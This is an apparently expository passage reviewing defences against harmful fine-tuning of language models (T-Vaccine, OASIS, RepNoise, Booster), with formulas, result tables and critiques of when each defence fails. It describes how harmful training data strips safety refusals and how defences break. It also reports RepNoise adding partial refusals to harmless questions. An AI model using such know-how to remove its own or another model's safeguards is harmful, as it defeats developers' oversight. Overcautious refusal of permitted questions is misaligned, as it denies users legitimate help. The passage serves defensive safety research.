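In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) perturbed the first few layers of Llama2-7B, then gradually more, to test whether all 32 need perturbing. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.60, with about the first 20 layers perturbed, and rose to 23.75 with all 32. Perturbing the last layers therefore used memory and made the defence worse.

Their method, T-Vaccine, avoids having to try every combination by using a small harmful dataset of 200 examples. Every 200 steps, it measures the length $s_l$ of the harmful gradient at each layer's output, and turns these lengths into probabilities:

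$$P_l = \frac{s_l}{s_1 + \dots + s_L}$$

At each step, T-Vaccine samples eight layers with probability proportional to the length of their harmful gradients, freezes the rest, and runs Vaccine's two passes on those eight. Frozen layers need much less stored information, so peak memory falls from 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB, which fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on SST2 with an enriched set of alignment data, which gave a much safer starting point than the original Vaccine experiments had.

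| Harmful ratio $p$ | Harmful score, SFT (%) | Harmful score, Vaccine (%) | Harmful score, T-Vaccine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 14.37 | 9.18 | 4.39 |
| 0.1 | 30.94 | 23.75 | 14.97 |
| 0.2 | 71.89 | 45.71 | 30.34 |
| 0.4 | 79.24 | 59.88 | 48.30 |
| Average | 39.49 | 27.95 | 19.76 |

The scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but this is a fairer test of resistance and a better result for Vaccine. All three models are safe on clean data, so a lower score further down the table reflects slower loss of safety. Vaccine's advantage over plain alignment is largest at $p = 0.2$, where it had almost vanished in the original experiment. On GSM8K, with 1,000 examples and 20 epochs, Vaccine cut the harmful score from 69.66 to 34.33 and T-Vaccine cut it to 17.96. Accuracy fell from 17.6% to 14.0% with either method, a loss of about a fifth of the customer's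 potential gain. Even with T-Vaccine, the harmful score on SST2 exceeded 30 when a fifth of the data was harmful.

The benefit also depends on the model. On Qwen2-7B, plain alignment already had a harmful score of only 2.59 at $p = 0.1$, so Vaccine (2.70) and T-Vaccine (2.40) had almost no room to improve on it. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the score was 68.26 with plain alignment, 34.13 with Vaccine and 25.55 with T-Vaccine.

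It is less certain that the harmful gradient identifies the right layers. T-Vaccine's harmful score of 14.97 at $p = 0.1$ is no better than the 14.60 from perturbing the first 20 layers, so the sampling seems to save memory more than it improves safety. Liu and colleagues don't report a version that draws its eight layers evenly at random, which would have settled the question. T-Vaccine's harmful score also showed no trend as $\rho$ went from 1 to 6 (14.77, 16.17, 14.97, 19.76, 10.56 and 16.57), which gives an idea of the noise. Differences of four or five points between single runs therefore mean little, though T-Vaccine's lead over Vaccine at the higher harmful ratios is much larger than that.

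### OASIS: removing the part that may help the attacker

In *OASIS*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that the perturbations in earlier defences often point in a bad direction. A perturbation like Vaccine's makes the safe answer to a prompt less likely, and because safe and harmful answers compete, it may also make the harmful answer more likely. Tang and colleagues say such conflicts with the harmful gradient can help the model learn harmful features during safety training, which is meant to suppress them.

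Their correction is to make each perturbation orthogonal, meaning at right angles, to the harmful gradient. If $h$ is the harmful gradient, the standard way to do this is to subtract the part of the perturbation that lies along $h$:

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon - \frac{\epsilon^{\top} h}{\|h\|^2}\, h$$

In the two-layer example, the second layer's perturbation was $(0, 1.6)$ and its alignment gradient was $(0, 4)$. Suppose its harmful gradient is $(3, -4)$. The original perturbation would then raise the alignment loss by 6.4 and lower the harmful loss by the same amount, pushing the model towards the harmful answer. The formula changes the perturbation to $(0.768, 0.576)$, which to a first approximation doesn't change the harmful loss. But it raises the alignment loss by only about 2.3, so it tests the model's refusals less severely unless it is scaled up again. The closer the two gradients are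 to parallel or opposite, the less of the original perturbation remains.

During training, OASIS also selects safety-critical layers and concentrates on them. On four language models tested with SST2, GSM8K and the news task, Tang and colleagues report harmful scores about 60% lower than those of competitive baselines, with stable performance on the customers' tasks. The reduction is relative, so a baseline score of 30 would become about 12.

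This large improvement is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind Vaccine. If harmful tuning breaks refusals by pushing the hidden states towards harmful answers, then the model should be trained to withstand a push in that direction, but OASIS removes that push from its training. Training against it may do more harm than good, as Tang and colleagues believe. Or much of the gain may come from choosing which layers to perturb, since perturbing 20 layers instead of 32 was enough to cut Vaccine's harmful score by more than a third. The 60% figure covers both changes together, so we can't use it to distinguish these explanations.

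## RepNoise: erasing what harmful tuning would draw on

Vaccine and its successors train a model to keep refusing when its hidden states shift, but they don't remove what the model knows about answering harmful requests. Representation noising, or RepNoise, is meant to erase that knowledge, so that harmful fine-tuning has little to recover. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) presents the method for models with released weights and tests it against each of the four immunization conditions, which a heavily overlapping team had proposed. A fine-tuning service could also apply RepNoise after ordinary safety training, before customers fine-tune the model.

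### Hidden or gone

RepNoise is based on the premise that ordinary safety training hides harmful abilities but leaves them recoverable. Rosati and colleagues cite studies in which safe behaviour depended on a small share of a model's weights, and others in which harmful features survived safety training but no longer affected the model's answers. Li and colleagues describe a related finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, and that removing it restores the old behaviour. If this is right, harmful fine-tuning is quick because the model has almost nothing to learn, and erasing the harmful abilities would force an attacker to teach them again.

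To say what "erasing" means, Rosati and colleagues use mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. For the input text $X$ and the model's hidden states $Z$, it is

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the text, in bits, and $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who can see the hidden states. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to be about any of eight topics, which is three bits of uncertainty. If the hidden states narrow the choice to two topics, one bit remains, so the mutual information is two bits. If they look the same whatever the topic, it is zero.

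Let $Y$ be the harmful answer an attacker wants from the model, and let $Z$ be the model's hidden states. Rosati and colleagues count information as removed when the mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ has fallen too low to predict $Y$ from $Z$.

### From training paths to information

The theory behind RepNoise starts from a model of how training moves between tasks. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, calculated the probability of a transition from one learning task to another and split it into two factors, one for the geometry of the loss landscape and one for how easily training can travel the path. Rosati and colleagues simplify it to

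$$p(\theta_0 \to \theta_*) \approx e^{-[L(\theta_*) - L(\theta_0)]} \int e^{-\int_0^{t_*} \nabla L(\theta_t)\, dt}\, d\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the weights at release, $\theta_*$ the weights that minimise the harmful loss $L$, and $t_*$ the length of the training run. The outer integral adds up the possible paths, and $\nabla L$ stands for the size of the gradient along each one. The defender controls only $\theta_0$, and wants to choose it so that $p$ is small. The argument then runs as follows:

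1. Raising the harmful loss at release puts the attacker further from the goal and makes the gradients along the way larger. Rosati and colleagues take both effects to lower $p$.
2. By a theorem of Wang and colleagues, a rise in the loss on the harmful answers means a fall in $I(Z;Y)$. Raising the loss therefore removes information in the sense defined above.
3. Whatever the output reveals about the input has to pass through the hidden states, so $I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$. Lowering $I(X;Z)$ limits how much a harmful prompt can shape the answer.

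Their own theorem concludes that the weights least likely to lead to a harmful model are the ones that minimise $I(X;Z)$ on harmful text.

Rosati and colleagues describe the formula as an approximation. They drop the randomness from training on small batches and set to zero a term for how the gradients spread out or converge around a path. They concede that this term might matter a great deal, and that including it would require information about the curvature of the loss.

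The proof has other gaps. As printed, the first factor in the formula works against the conclusion. If the harmful loss at the end of the attack is 1, then a starting loss of 2 makes the factor $e^{1}$, about 2.7, and a starting loss of 4 makes it $e^{3}$, about 20. A higher starting loss therefore makes the transition more likely, as you might expect of a process that tends to reduce loss. The conclusion could survive if the second factor shrank by more than the first one grew, but the proof doesn't compare them. The last step is also weak because $I(X;Z)$ is only an upper limit. If the true value is three bits, lowering the limit from ten bits to five need not change it. Only lowering the limit to zero, or close to it, would guarantee the result. The theorem is better read as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee that it works.

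### Three terms and a distance

The loss that RepNoise minimises has three parts:

$$L_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{safe}} + a\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - b\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on safe answers, which preserves the model's harmless behaviour. The last term is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign. Without the middle term, this would be nearly the same loss that reduced a model's answers to unconnected words in the team's earlier demonstration. Rosati and colleagues call that two-part version adversarial loss and use it as a baseline. They object that a model can satisfy it by changing only its last few layers, so the earlier layers still hold everything an attacker needs.

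The middle term addresses this by pushing the hidden states of harmful text towards Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve. Hidden states that were pure noise would carry no information about the text. In theory, the right measure of how far they are from noise is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, but calculating it requires the exact probability distribution of the hidden states, and the defender has only a sample of them. RepNoise therefore uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which works directly on samples:

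$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are hidden states from harmful text, $u$ and $u'$ are noise samples, and $k$ is a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The distance is zero if the two collections are indistinguishable, and large if the harmful hidden states cluster together, because they then resemble each other much more than they resemble noise.

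Replacing KL divergence with MMD weakens the link to the theory. The KL version compares the hidden states for each input with noise, whereas MMD compares the whole collection with noise. Because a language model always turns the same text into the same hidden states, the collection could look exactly like noise while each member still identified its own text, much as an encrypted message looks random but can be fully recovered with the key. A low MMD therefore doesn't show that the information in harmful text has been removed.

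RepNoise applies the noise term and the harmful-loss term at every layer. It computes a middle layer's harmful loss by feeding that layer's hidden states directly into the final part of the model, the language model head, which turns them into word probabilities. It then averages these losses over the layers and takes the logarithm, because the harmful loss can otherwise grow until it dominates the other terms.

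The training data consist of 10,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. A mask leaves the shared prompt out of the noise and harmful-loss terms, so the model can still interpret the request it should refuse. The process took just under two hours on four A40 graphics cards, compared with 26 minutes for the larger attacks it was meant to stop.

In the main experiment, one of the two weights, $a$ and $b$, is 1 and the other is 0.001. The paper swaps the two symbols between its formula and its algorithm, so it is unclear which weight has which value.

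### Resistance on Llama2-7B-chat

Unlike the original Vaccine experiments, these experiments started from a model that reliably refuses. Each attack trained Llama2-7B-chat for one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples, all harmful (a harmful ratio of 1). The harmful score here is the average probability of harm, from 0 to 1, that a classifier assigned to the model's answers to 300 unseen prompts.

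| Attack (learning rate, examples) | No defence | More safety training | Vaccine ($\rho = 10$) | Adversarial loss | Security Vectors | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
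| $6\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

RepNoise kept the score between 0.08 and 0.13, while the undefended model ended between 0.47 and 0.74. Vaccine and adversarial loss helped only against the weakest attack. Security Vectors, a defence that requires control of the customer's training run, worked well at the lowest learning rate but became less effective as the rate rose. RepNoise also worked when the attack trained the model to continue toxic text, with scores of at most 0.07, compared with 0.40 to 0.74 without a defence. Attacks at still higher learning rates did succeed.

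In this table the defence and the attack used the same examples, which is the best case for a defender. The overlap seems to matter little, since the scores were still 0.08 to 0.12 when Rosati and colleagues gave 5,000 examples to the defence and 5,000 different ones to the attack.

The random seed matters more. The seed is an arbitrary number that fixes details such as the order of the training examples, and a dependable method should give similar results with any seed. The table uses seed 42. After the strongest attack, the score was 0.75 with seed 7 and 0.77 with seed 17, so the defence failed completely in both cases. The results are just as sensitive to the defender's own settings. Against the same attack, doubling the defence's learning rate gave 0.74, training it for two epochs instead of one gave 0.78, and using 1,000 pairs instead of 10,000 gave 0.73. A provider could try many versions,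 attack each one and release the best, but it would know only that this version survived those attacks.

Some of the low scores also come from broken models. At two learning rates between those in the table, $4\times10^{-5}$ and $7\times10^{-5}$, the RepNoise model scored 0.00 because its text had become incoherent. Rosati and colleagues also applied the method to Llama2-13B-chat and four Qwen models, searching for settings separately for each. They reported scores of at most 0.12 after the attacks, and noted that the lowest often came from models that had collapsed.

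RepNoise also depends on earlier safety training. On the version of Llama2-7B without that training, it cut the harmful score from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate raised the score to 0.63.

### What the model keeps

RepNoise only slightly lowers scores on standard ability tests. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 0.46 to 0.45, and no other benchmark score fell by more than 0.02. This meets the stability condition as most papers measure it.

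RepNoise did worse on a test of excessive caution, made up of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as asking for the definition of a bomb. The original model fully answered 88% of them and the RepNoise model 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, in which the model answers but adds an ethical objection. Rosati and colleagues call the increase in refusals small but significant, though users would notice a 17-point drop. The training data may be responsible, since its only safe answers are replies to harmful prompts, and it has no examples of the model answering harmless questions that sound dangerous.

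The stability condition also covers attacks by prompt. On 64 test requests, an automated search for misleading text succeeded 11% of the time against the original model (about seven successes) and 5% against the RepNoise model (about three). The difference could easily be chance. Three other prompting methods never succeeded against either model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that RepNoise neither improves nor weakens safety against prompts, and that developers should add it to their other defences rather than replace any.

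To test trainability, they fine-tuned both models on five tasks that turn ordinary sentences into structured records, such as extracting the name and price range from a restaurant description. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the model's output and the correct one.

| Task | Undefended, before and after | RepNoise, before and after | Harmful score after a later attack, undefended | Harmful score after a later attack, RepNoise |
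|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO (video games) | 0.19, 0.83 | 0.20, 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| E2E NLG (restaurants) | 0.20, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| DART (mixed topics) | 0.23, 0.53 | 0.25, 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CACAPO (news) | 0.18, 0.66 | 0.18, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Conversational Weather | 0.06, 0.25 | 0.08, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

After one epoch, the two models were level on every task. This is good evidence because both began with low scores. The last two columns show the results of a small harmful attack after the harmless training. The defence mostly held, but after the news task the harmful score reached 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the same attack on a fresh RepNoise model. Harmless training may therefore weaken the defence.

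RepNoise worked less well against training that makes a model more obedient in general. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of their later replies from 1 to 5. The undefended model went from 1.02 to 1.68 and the RepNoise model from 1.16 to 2.13. After fine-tuning on ten examples of an assistant that obeys every order, the undefended model rose to 4.2 and the RepNoise model to 3.4. The defended model was therefore more harmful than the undefended one in the first case and still far from safe in the second, although the paper presents both as attacks that RepNoise defends against. The Alpaca case resembles what a careless customer of a fine-tuning service might do.

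### New kinds of harm

Rosati and colleagues withheld five of the 14 BeaverTails categories from the defence, including violence and privacy violations, and then attacked with 1,000 examples from each of the five. RepNoise kept every score at or below 0.14, while the undefended model reached 0.40 to 0.81. This counts as cross-domain generalization under the immunization conditions, but the withheld categories came from the same dataset, with questions and answers in the same style.

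The defence failed when the attack used questions from a different dataset. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful questions in 11 categories, similar to BeaverTails but with different sources and formatting. After an attack with 100 of these questions, repeated for 25 epochs, a model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.74. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions gave 0.06, so the failure came from the new data, not the longer training. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defence reduced the score to 0.01. A larger shift, from harmful questions to toxic text, was worse in one respect, because even the weakest attack raised the toxicity score of a model defended with BeaverTails to 0.63, compared with 0.40 for a model with no defence.

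Rosati and colleagues don't regard this result as surprising or a major limitation, since neural networks often do badly on unfamiliar data. But an attacker can easily find a different set of harmful questions. The result is also evidence against the claim that RepNoise erases harmful knowledge. A hundred examples can't teach a model how to answer harmful questions across many subjects, so the model must have kept most of what it needed. Some HEx-PHI categories, such as malware, have no counterpart in BeaverTails and were never a target of the defence, which could partly explain the result. But many of the other categories do overlap, and if the defence had erased that knowledge, the model should be unable to use it however the question is phrased.

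### Looking for the missing information

Rosati and colleagues believe RepNoise works because it removes harmful information at every depth of the network. Their most direct test was to repeat the defence with some layers frozen and then attack the resulting model.

| Frozen during the defence | $3\times10^{-5}$, 1k | $3\times10^{-5}$, 10k | $6\times10^{-5}$, 1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
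| Language model head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Without changes to the earliest layers, the defence disappears. Li and colleagues take this to mean that harmful information has to be removed starting in the lower layers. The experiment shows that the defence has to change the early layers, but not whether those changes erase anything. Two rows also seem inconsistent, since freezing the last layer alone ruined the defence against 10,000 examples, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which should include the last one, did no damage. Given how much the results vary with the seed, that 0.67 may be an unlucky run.

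A second test measured the likelihood the model assigns to harmful text at each layer, again using the language model head. Adversarial loss lowered this likelihood mainly in the last layers, while RepNoise lowered it fairly evenly throughout. But RepNoise trains the model to lower this same measurement across its layers, so the test confirms that the training met its objective but doesn't show whether an attacker could reverse it.

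Linear probes provide more independent evidence. A linear probe is a very simple classifier trained to read one fact from a model's hidden states, in this case whether the text is harmful. Low accuracy means that the fact is either missing or stored in a form too complicated for the probe. Rosati and colleagues trained probes on 15,000 examples and found clearly lower accuracy for RepNoise than for the original model. However, they used an earlier version of the defence, with a weight of 4 instead of the main version's 0.001. In a separate comparison, that setting resisted poorly, with a harmful score of 0.65 after the strongest attack. When they repeated the probe test at the main setting, average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than for the original model, which could be chance. The version that resisted well had therefore lost almost none of the information that the probe looks for.

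The probes may measure the wrong ability. They test whether a model can recognise harmful text, which it must be able to do to refuse harmful requests. A defender wants to erase the knowledge of how to write a harmful answer, and a yes-or-no probe gives little evidence about that.

Rosati and colleagues also tested RepNoise with one term at a time removed from the loss. Without the noise term, it still held the weakest attack to 0.08 but failed against the strongest, which reached 0.71. Without the term that raises the harmful loss, the weakest attack reached 0.77, well above the 0.47 for a model with no defence. The theorem recommends the noise term, yet on its own that term made the model easier to attack. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noise alone may strip out irrelevant detail and leave hidden states that are more efficient to learn from.

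The strongest evidence against erasure comes from a later paper with the same first author, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). In it, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues wrote that existing defences of this kind lack theoretical grounding, and re-examined why they work. The singular values of a RepNoise model's weight matrices hardly differed from those of the original model. In the runs where the defence held, training drifted into a region where the gradients were tiny and the loss stopped changing. This fits badly with the original theory, in which large gradients along the training path protect the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues instead attribute the resistance to local flatness, meaning that the loss surface slopes so gently in the directions that matter for the harmful task that ordinary training steps achieve little.

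They then altered the shape of the loss surface without changing the model's outputs. In a setting where the RepNoise model had resisted 510 training steps, it now learned the unwanted material in about 26, close to the 20 an undefended model needed after the same change. This test used a RepNoise version of a newer Llama model and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, so the result may not carry over exactly to the original experiments. But the alteration gave the model no new knowledge, so missing knowledge can't have been what held the training back.

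## Booster: reducing how much a harmful training step achieves

When RepNoise worked, it seems to have done so by leaving the harmful loss with almost no slope for training to follow, although it was designed to erase knowledge. Booster is designed to make that slope gentle. During safety training, the provider repeatedly simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, measures how much the step lowers the harmful loss, and trains the model to reduce that drop. Huang and colleagues presented the method in a talk at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Like RepNoise, Booster needs both a harmful dataset and an alignment dataset.

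### One harmful step

Let $h(w)$ be the harmful loss of a model with weights $w$. A harmful perturbation is one training step down this loss:

$$w \rightarrow w - \eta\,\nabla h(w)$$

Huang and colleagues call such steps the root reason harmful fine-tuning succeeds. As evidence, they report, as they also do in their survey, that training only on harmful data makes an aligned model harmful, while training only on a benign task barely changes it. The benign task here was SST2, and training on it slightly raised the harmful loss.

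This explains little, because harmful fine-tuning consists of such steps and the comparison doesn't identify what they change inside the model. But it does give the provider something to measure and reduce before release, namely how much one harmful step achieves.

### The objective and its three gradients

Booster minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\Big(h(w) - h(w')\Big), \qquad w' = w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}$$

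Here $f$ is the loss on the alignment dataset, and $w'$ is the model's weights after one simulated harmful step. Dividing the gradient by its norm makes the step exactly $\alpha$ long, however large the gradient is. The bracketed term is the drop in harmful loss that the step causes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that drop is penalized.

Because the penalty is a difference between two harmful losses, adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Unlike RepNoise, Booster therefore doesn't reward a high harmful loss. Huang and colleagues first tried to maximize the harmful loss after the simulated step, an approach close to that of TAR, a method from the same period that simulates longer attacks. In their attempt, the loss exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

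Each training step goes as follows:

1. The provider takes a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers and computes the alignment gradient $\nabla f(w)$.
2. It takes a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers and computes the harmful gradient $\nabla h(w)$.
3. It moves the weights temporarily to $w'$ and computes the harmful gradient again on the same batch, which gives $\nabla h(w')$.
4. It returns to the original weights and updates them with all three gradients:

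$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\Big(\nabla f(w) + \lambda\big(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')\big)\Big)$$

This update leaves out part of the true gradient. The direction of the simulated step depends on $w$, so changing $w$ also changes that direction slightly. Accounting for this change requires the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss, which has a trillion entries for a million trainable weights. Huang and colleagues treat the direction as fixed, a shortcut from meta-learning, where researchers train models to adapt well after a few steps.

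For a small $\alpha$, the shortcut introduces little error, since the missing term shrinks with $\alpha^2$ and the difference between the two harmful gradients shrinks only with $\alpha$. However, the missing term is also divided by the length of the harmful gradient, which Booster is designed to reduce, so the approximation gets worse as that gradient gets smaller.

### Why a smaller drop means a flatter surface

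If $\alpha$ is small, a straight line approximates the harmful loss well between $w$ and $w'$:

$$h(w') \approx h(w) - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)^{\top}\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|} = h(w) - \alpha\,\|\nabla h(w)\|$$

The drop is therefore about $\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|$, the step length times the steepness of the slope. Booster in effect minimises $f(w) + \lambda\alpha\|\nabla h(w)\|$, which favours weights where the harmful loss is flat. With the default $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty is half the length of the harmful gradient.

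Suppose a model has a single weight, $w = 2$, and the harmful loss is $h(w) = w^2/2$. The slope there is 2, so a step of length 0.1 down the slope leads to $w' = 1.9$. The loss falls from 2 to 1.805, a drop of 0.195, while the straight-line estimate of the drop is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The difference of 0.005 is due to the curvature of the loss.

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, had already penalized gradient length for a different purpose. They trained image classifiers to minimize the ordinary training loss and settle in flat parts of it, because such models tend to do better on new images. They also avoided the Hessian by comparing the gradients at two nearby points. They warn that the points must be close enough for the approximation to hold, but not so close that the two gradients are almost identical.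 Booster applies the same kind of penalty to a loss that the provider does not want the model to minimize.

Huang and colleagues infer the flatter surface from how the loss falls during an attack. Nguyen and colleagues give more direct evidence in *Antibody*. They aligned a model using Booster's update with a $\lambda$ that changes from step to step, and the gradients on individual harmful examples were clearly smaller than after plain supervised alignment (SFT).

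### Flat near the top or near the bottom

The harmful loss can also be flat at a dangerous point. In the one-weight example, the penalty is about $0.1|w|$, which is smallest at $w = 0$, where the model has learned the harmful task perfectly. The update subtracts the second harmful gradient, 1.9, from the first, 2, and the remaining 0.1 pushes $w$ towards zero.

At $w = 0.1$ the simulated step lowers the harmful loss by only 0.005. A plateau with a harmful loss of 4 and a slope of 0.05 would give the same drop. The penalty is therefore as small on the plateau, where the model has hardly begun learning to be harmful, as it is at $w = 0.1$, where the model has nearly finished. Where the surface curves downward, as it does near the top of a hill, the update instead moves the weights uphill, towards the plateau. As Nguyen and colleagues point out in their later work on plateaus, a small gradient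 guarantees a nearby harmful minimum only if the surface curves appreciably in every direction.

Keeping the model away from the harmful minimum is thus up to the alignment loss. In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues argue that lowering this loss forces the harmful loss to stay high. Huang and colleagues tracked both losses on Llama2-7B during safety training, and their figures don't quite support that:

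| | Alignment loss | Harmful loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 1.284 | 1.582 |
| After 10,000 steps of SFT | 0.013 | 3.920 |
| After 10,000 steps of Booster | 0.019 | 1.736 |

Both models learned the safe answers, but SFT more than doubled the loss on harmful answers, while Booster hardly changed it. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, the Booster model gives each token in a harmful answer a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 2% for the SFT model.

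Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on SST2 data with a harmful ratio of 10%. Booster's harmful loss started lower but fell slowly. The SFT model's harmful loss fell sharply and was well below Booster's after 2,000 steps. They call Booster's low starting point strange, and conjecture that the penalty changes how learning safe answers affects the loss on harmful ones.

The Booster model refuses at release and its harmful loss can still fall, so it isn't at a harmful minimum. It's less clear how the model can refuse while assigning such high probability to harmful answers. The rise in harmful loss may be concentrated in the opening words. In an answer of 100 pieces, making the first piece three million times less likely adds about 15 to the total loss but only 0.15 to the average, which is roughly the rise in the table. The model would then almost never begin a harmful answer,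 though it could easily continue one. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the loss piece by piece, so this explanation is a guess.

This result fits poorly with the theory behind RepNoise, that a high harmful loss at release protects the model. The model with the higher loss lost its safety alignment first, so how quickly the loss falls during harmful fine-tuning seems to matter more than how high it starts.

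### Results against more harmful data

The main experiments used Llama2-7B with 5,000 alignment examples and 5,000 harmful examples. The attack used different harmful examples from the same source. The customer dataset had 1,000 examples, mostly from SST2, and fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs. Each harmful score comes from 1,000 test prompts.

| Harmful ratio $p$ | SFT (%) | RepNoise (%) | Vaccine (%) | Booster (%) |
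|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.15 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| Average | 33.58 | 31.02 | 28.20 | 10.94 |

All four models are safe after clean fine-tuning, so the later rows measure resistance rather than an initial difference. Booster cuts the average harmful score by two-thirds. The comparison may be unfair to RepNoise, which depends on earlier safety training that this version of Llama2-7B lacked.

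Booster also did slightly better on the customer's task, with an average accuracy of 93.0% compared with 90.4% for SFT. Nearly all of this improvement in trainability comes from the clean dataset, where the SFT model reached only 81.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that plain alignment overfitted, making the model refuse harmless questions too.

Larger datasets wear the defence down, even when the harmful ratio stays at 0.1:

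| Customer examples | Harmful examples among them | SFT (%) | Vaccine (%) | Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

As with Vaccine, the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, but the length of training also matters. With 200 harmful examples, Booster's score is 25.5 in a dataset of 1,000 and 33.6 in a dataset of 2,000. Both runs make 20 passes through the data, so the larger dataset takes twice as many training steps.

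This is expected from the mathematics, because the penalty flattens the harmful loss only within about $\alpha$ of the released weights. A long attack can move the model out of this flat region, and Booster's training does not control the slope beyond it.

There is also some doubt about the data, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the BeaverTails subsets commonly used for alignment, attack and testing in these experiments overlap. They built separate sets and repeated the SST2 test three times with a harmful ratio of 0.2. Booster's average harmful score was 14.3, compared with 36.3 for SFT. Both scores are lower than in the original experiment, but Booster's is again about 60% below SFT's.

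### Results on other tasks and models

At a harmful ratio of 0.1, Booster lowered the harmful score on sorting news articles from 30.7 to 7.1 and raised accuracy from 85.9% to 87.2%. The paper reports inconsistent harmful scores for GSM8K, the school mathematics task. The main comparison gives 14.8 for SFT and 6.4 for Booster, while a more detailed test at the same ratio gives 23.2 and 9.5. The SFT and RepNoise figures in the main comparison match the detailed test's results for a ratio of 0.05, so the main comparison's GSM8K results probably came from runs at half the stated ratio.

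On GSM8K, Booster's lead over Vaccine in harmful score shrank to one point in the detailed test, where Vaccine scored 10.5. The two differed more in accuracy on the customer's task, which was 18.1% with Booster, 16.1% with SFT and 13.6% with Vaccine.

Booster's weakest result was on AlpacaEval, where the customer's data consist of general instructions with good answers. It lowered the harmful score only from 40.7 to 36.7, which could be chance. Lisa, a defence that returns to safety examples during the customer's fine-tuning, reached 14.3. Nguyen and colleagues later found a similar result on this task, with 36.9 for Booster and 39.5 for SFT. Longer training may explain the failure, since Huang and colleagues trained for about 7,000 steps (100 epochs on 700 examples), compared with 2,000 for SST2. Training on general instructions may also weaken refusals more than training on labelling film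 reviews does. The result matters for a real service because customers commonly want a general assistant.

Booster also worked on other models. On SST2, it reduced the harmful score from 64.3 to 11.2 on Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 on Qwen2-7B. Accuracy fell by less than one point on Gemma2-9B and rose by a similar amount on Qwen2-7B.

Huang and colleagues also measured how safety training alone affects general ability. Before any customer tuning, Gemma2-9B answered 13.4% of the GSM8K questions correctly after Booster, 13.8% after SFT and 9.5% after Vaccine. Booster did almost no damage on this test, but one mathematics test is narrow evidence that general ability is stable.

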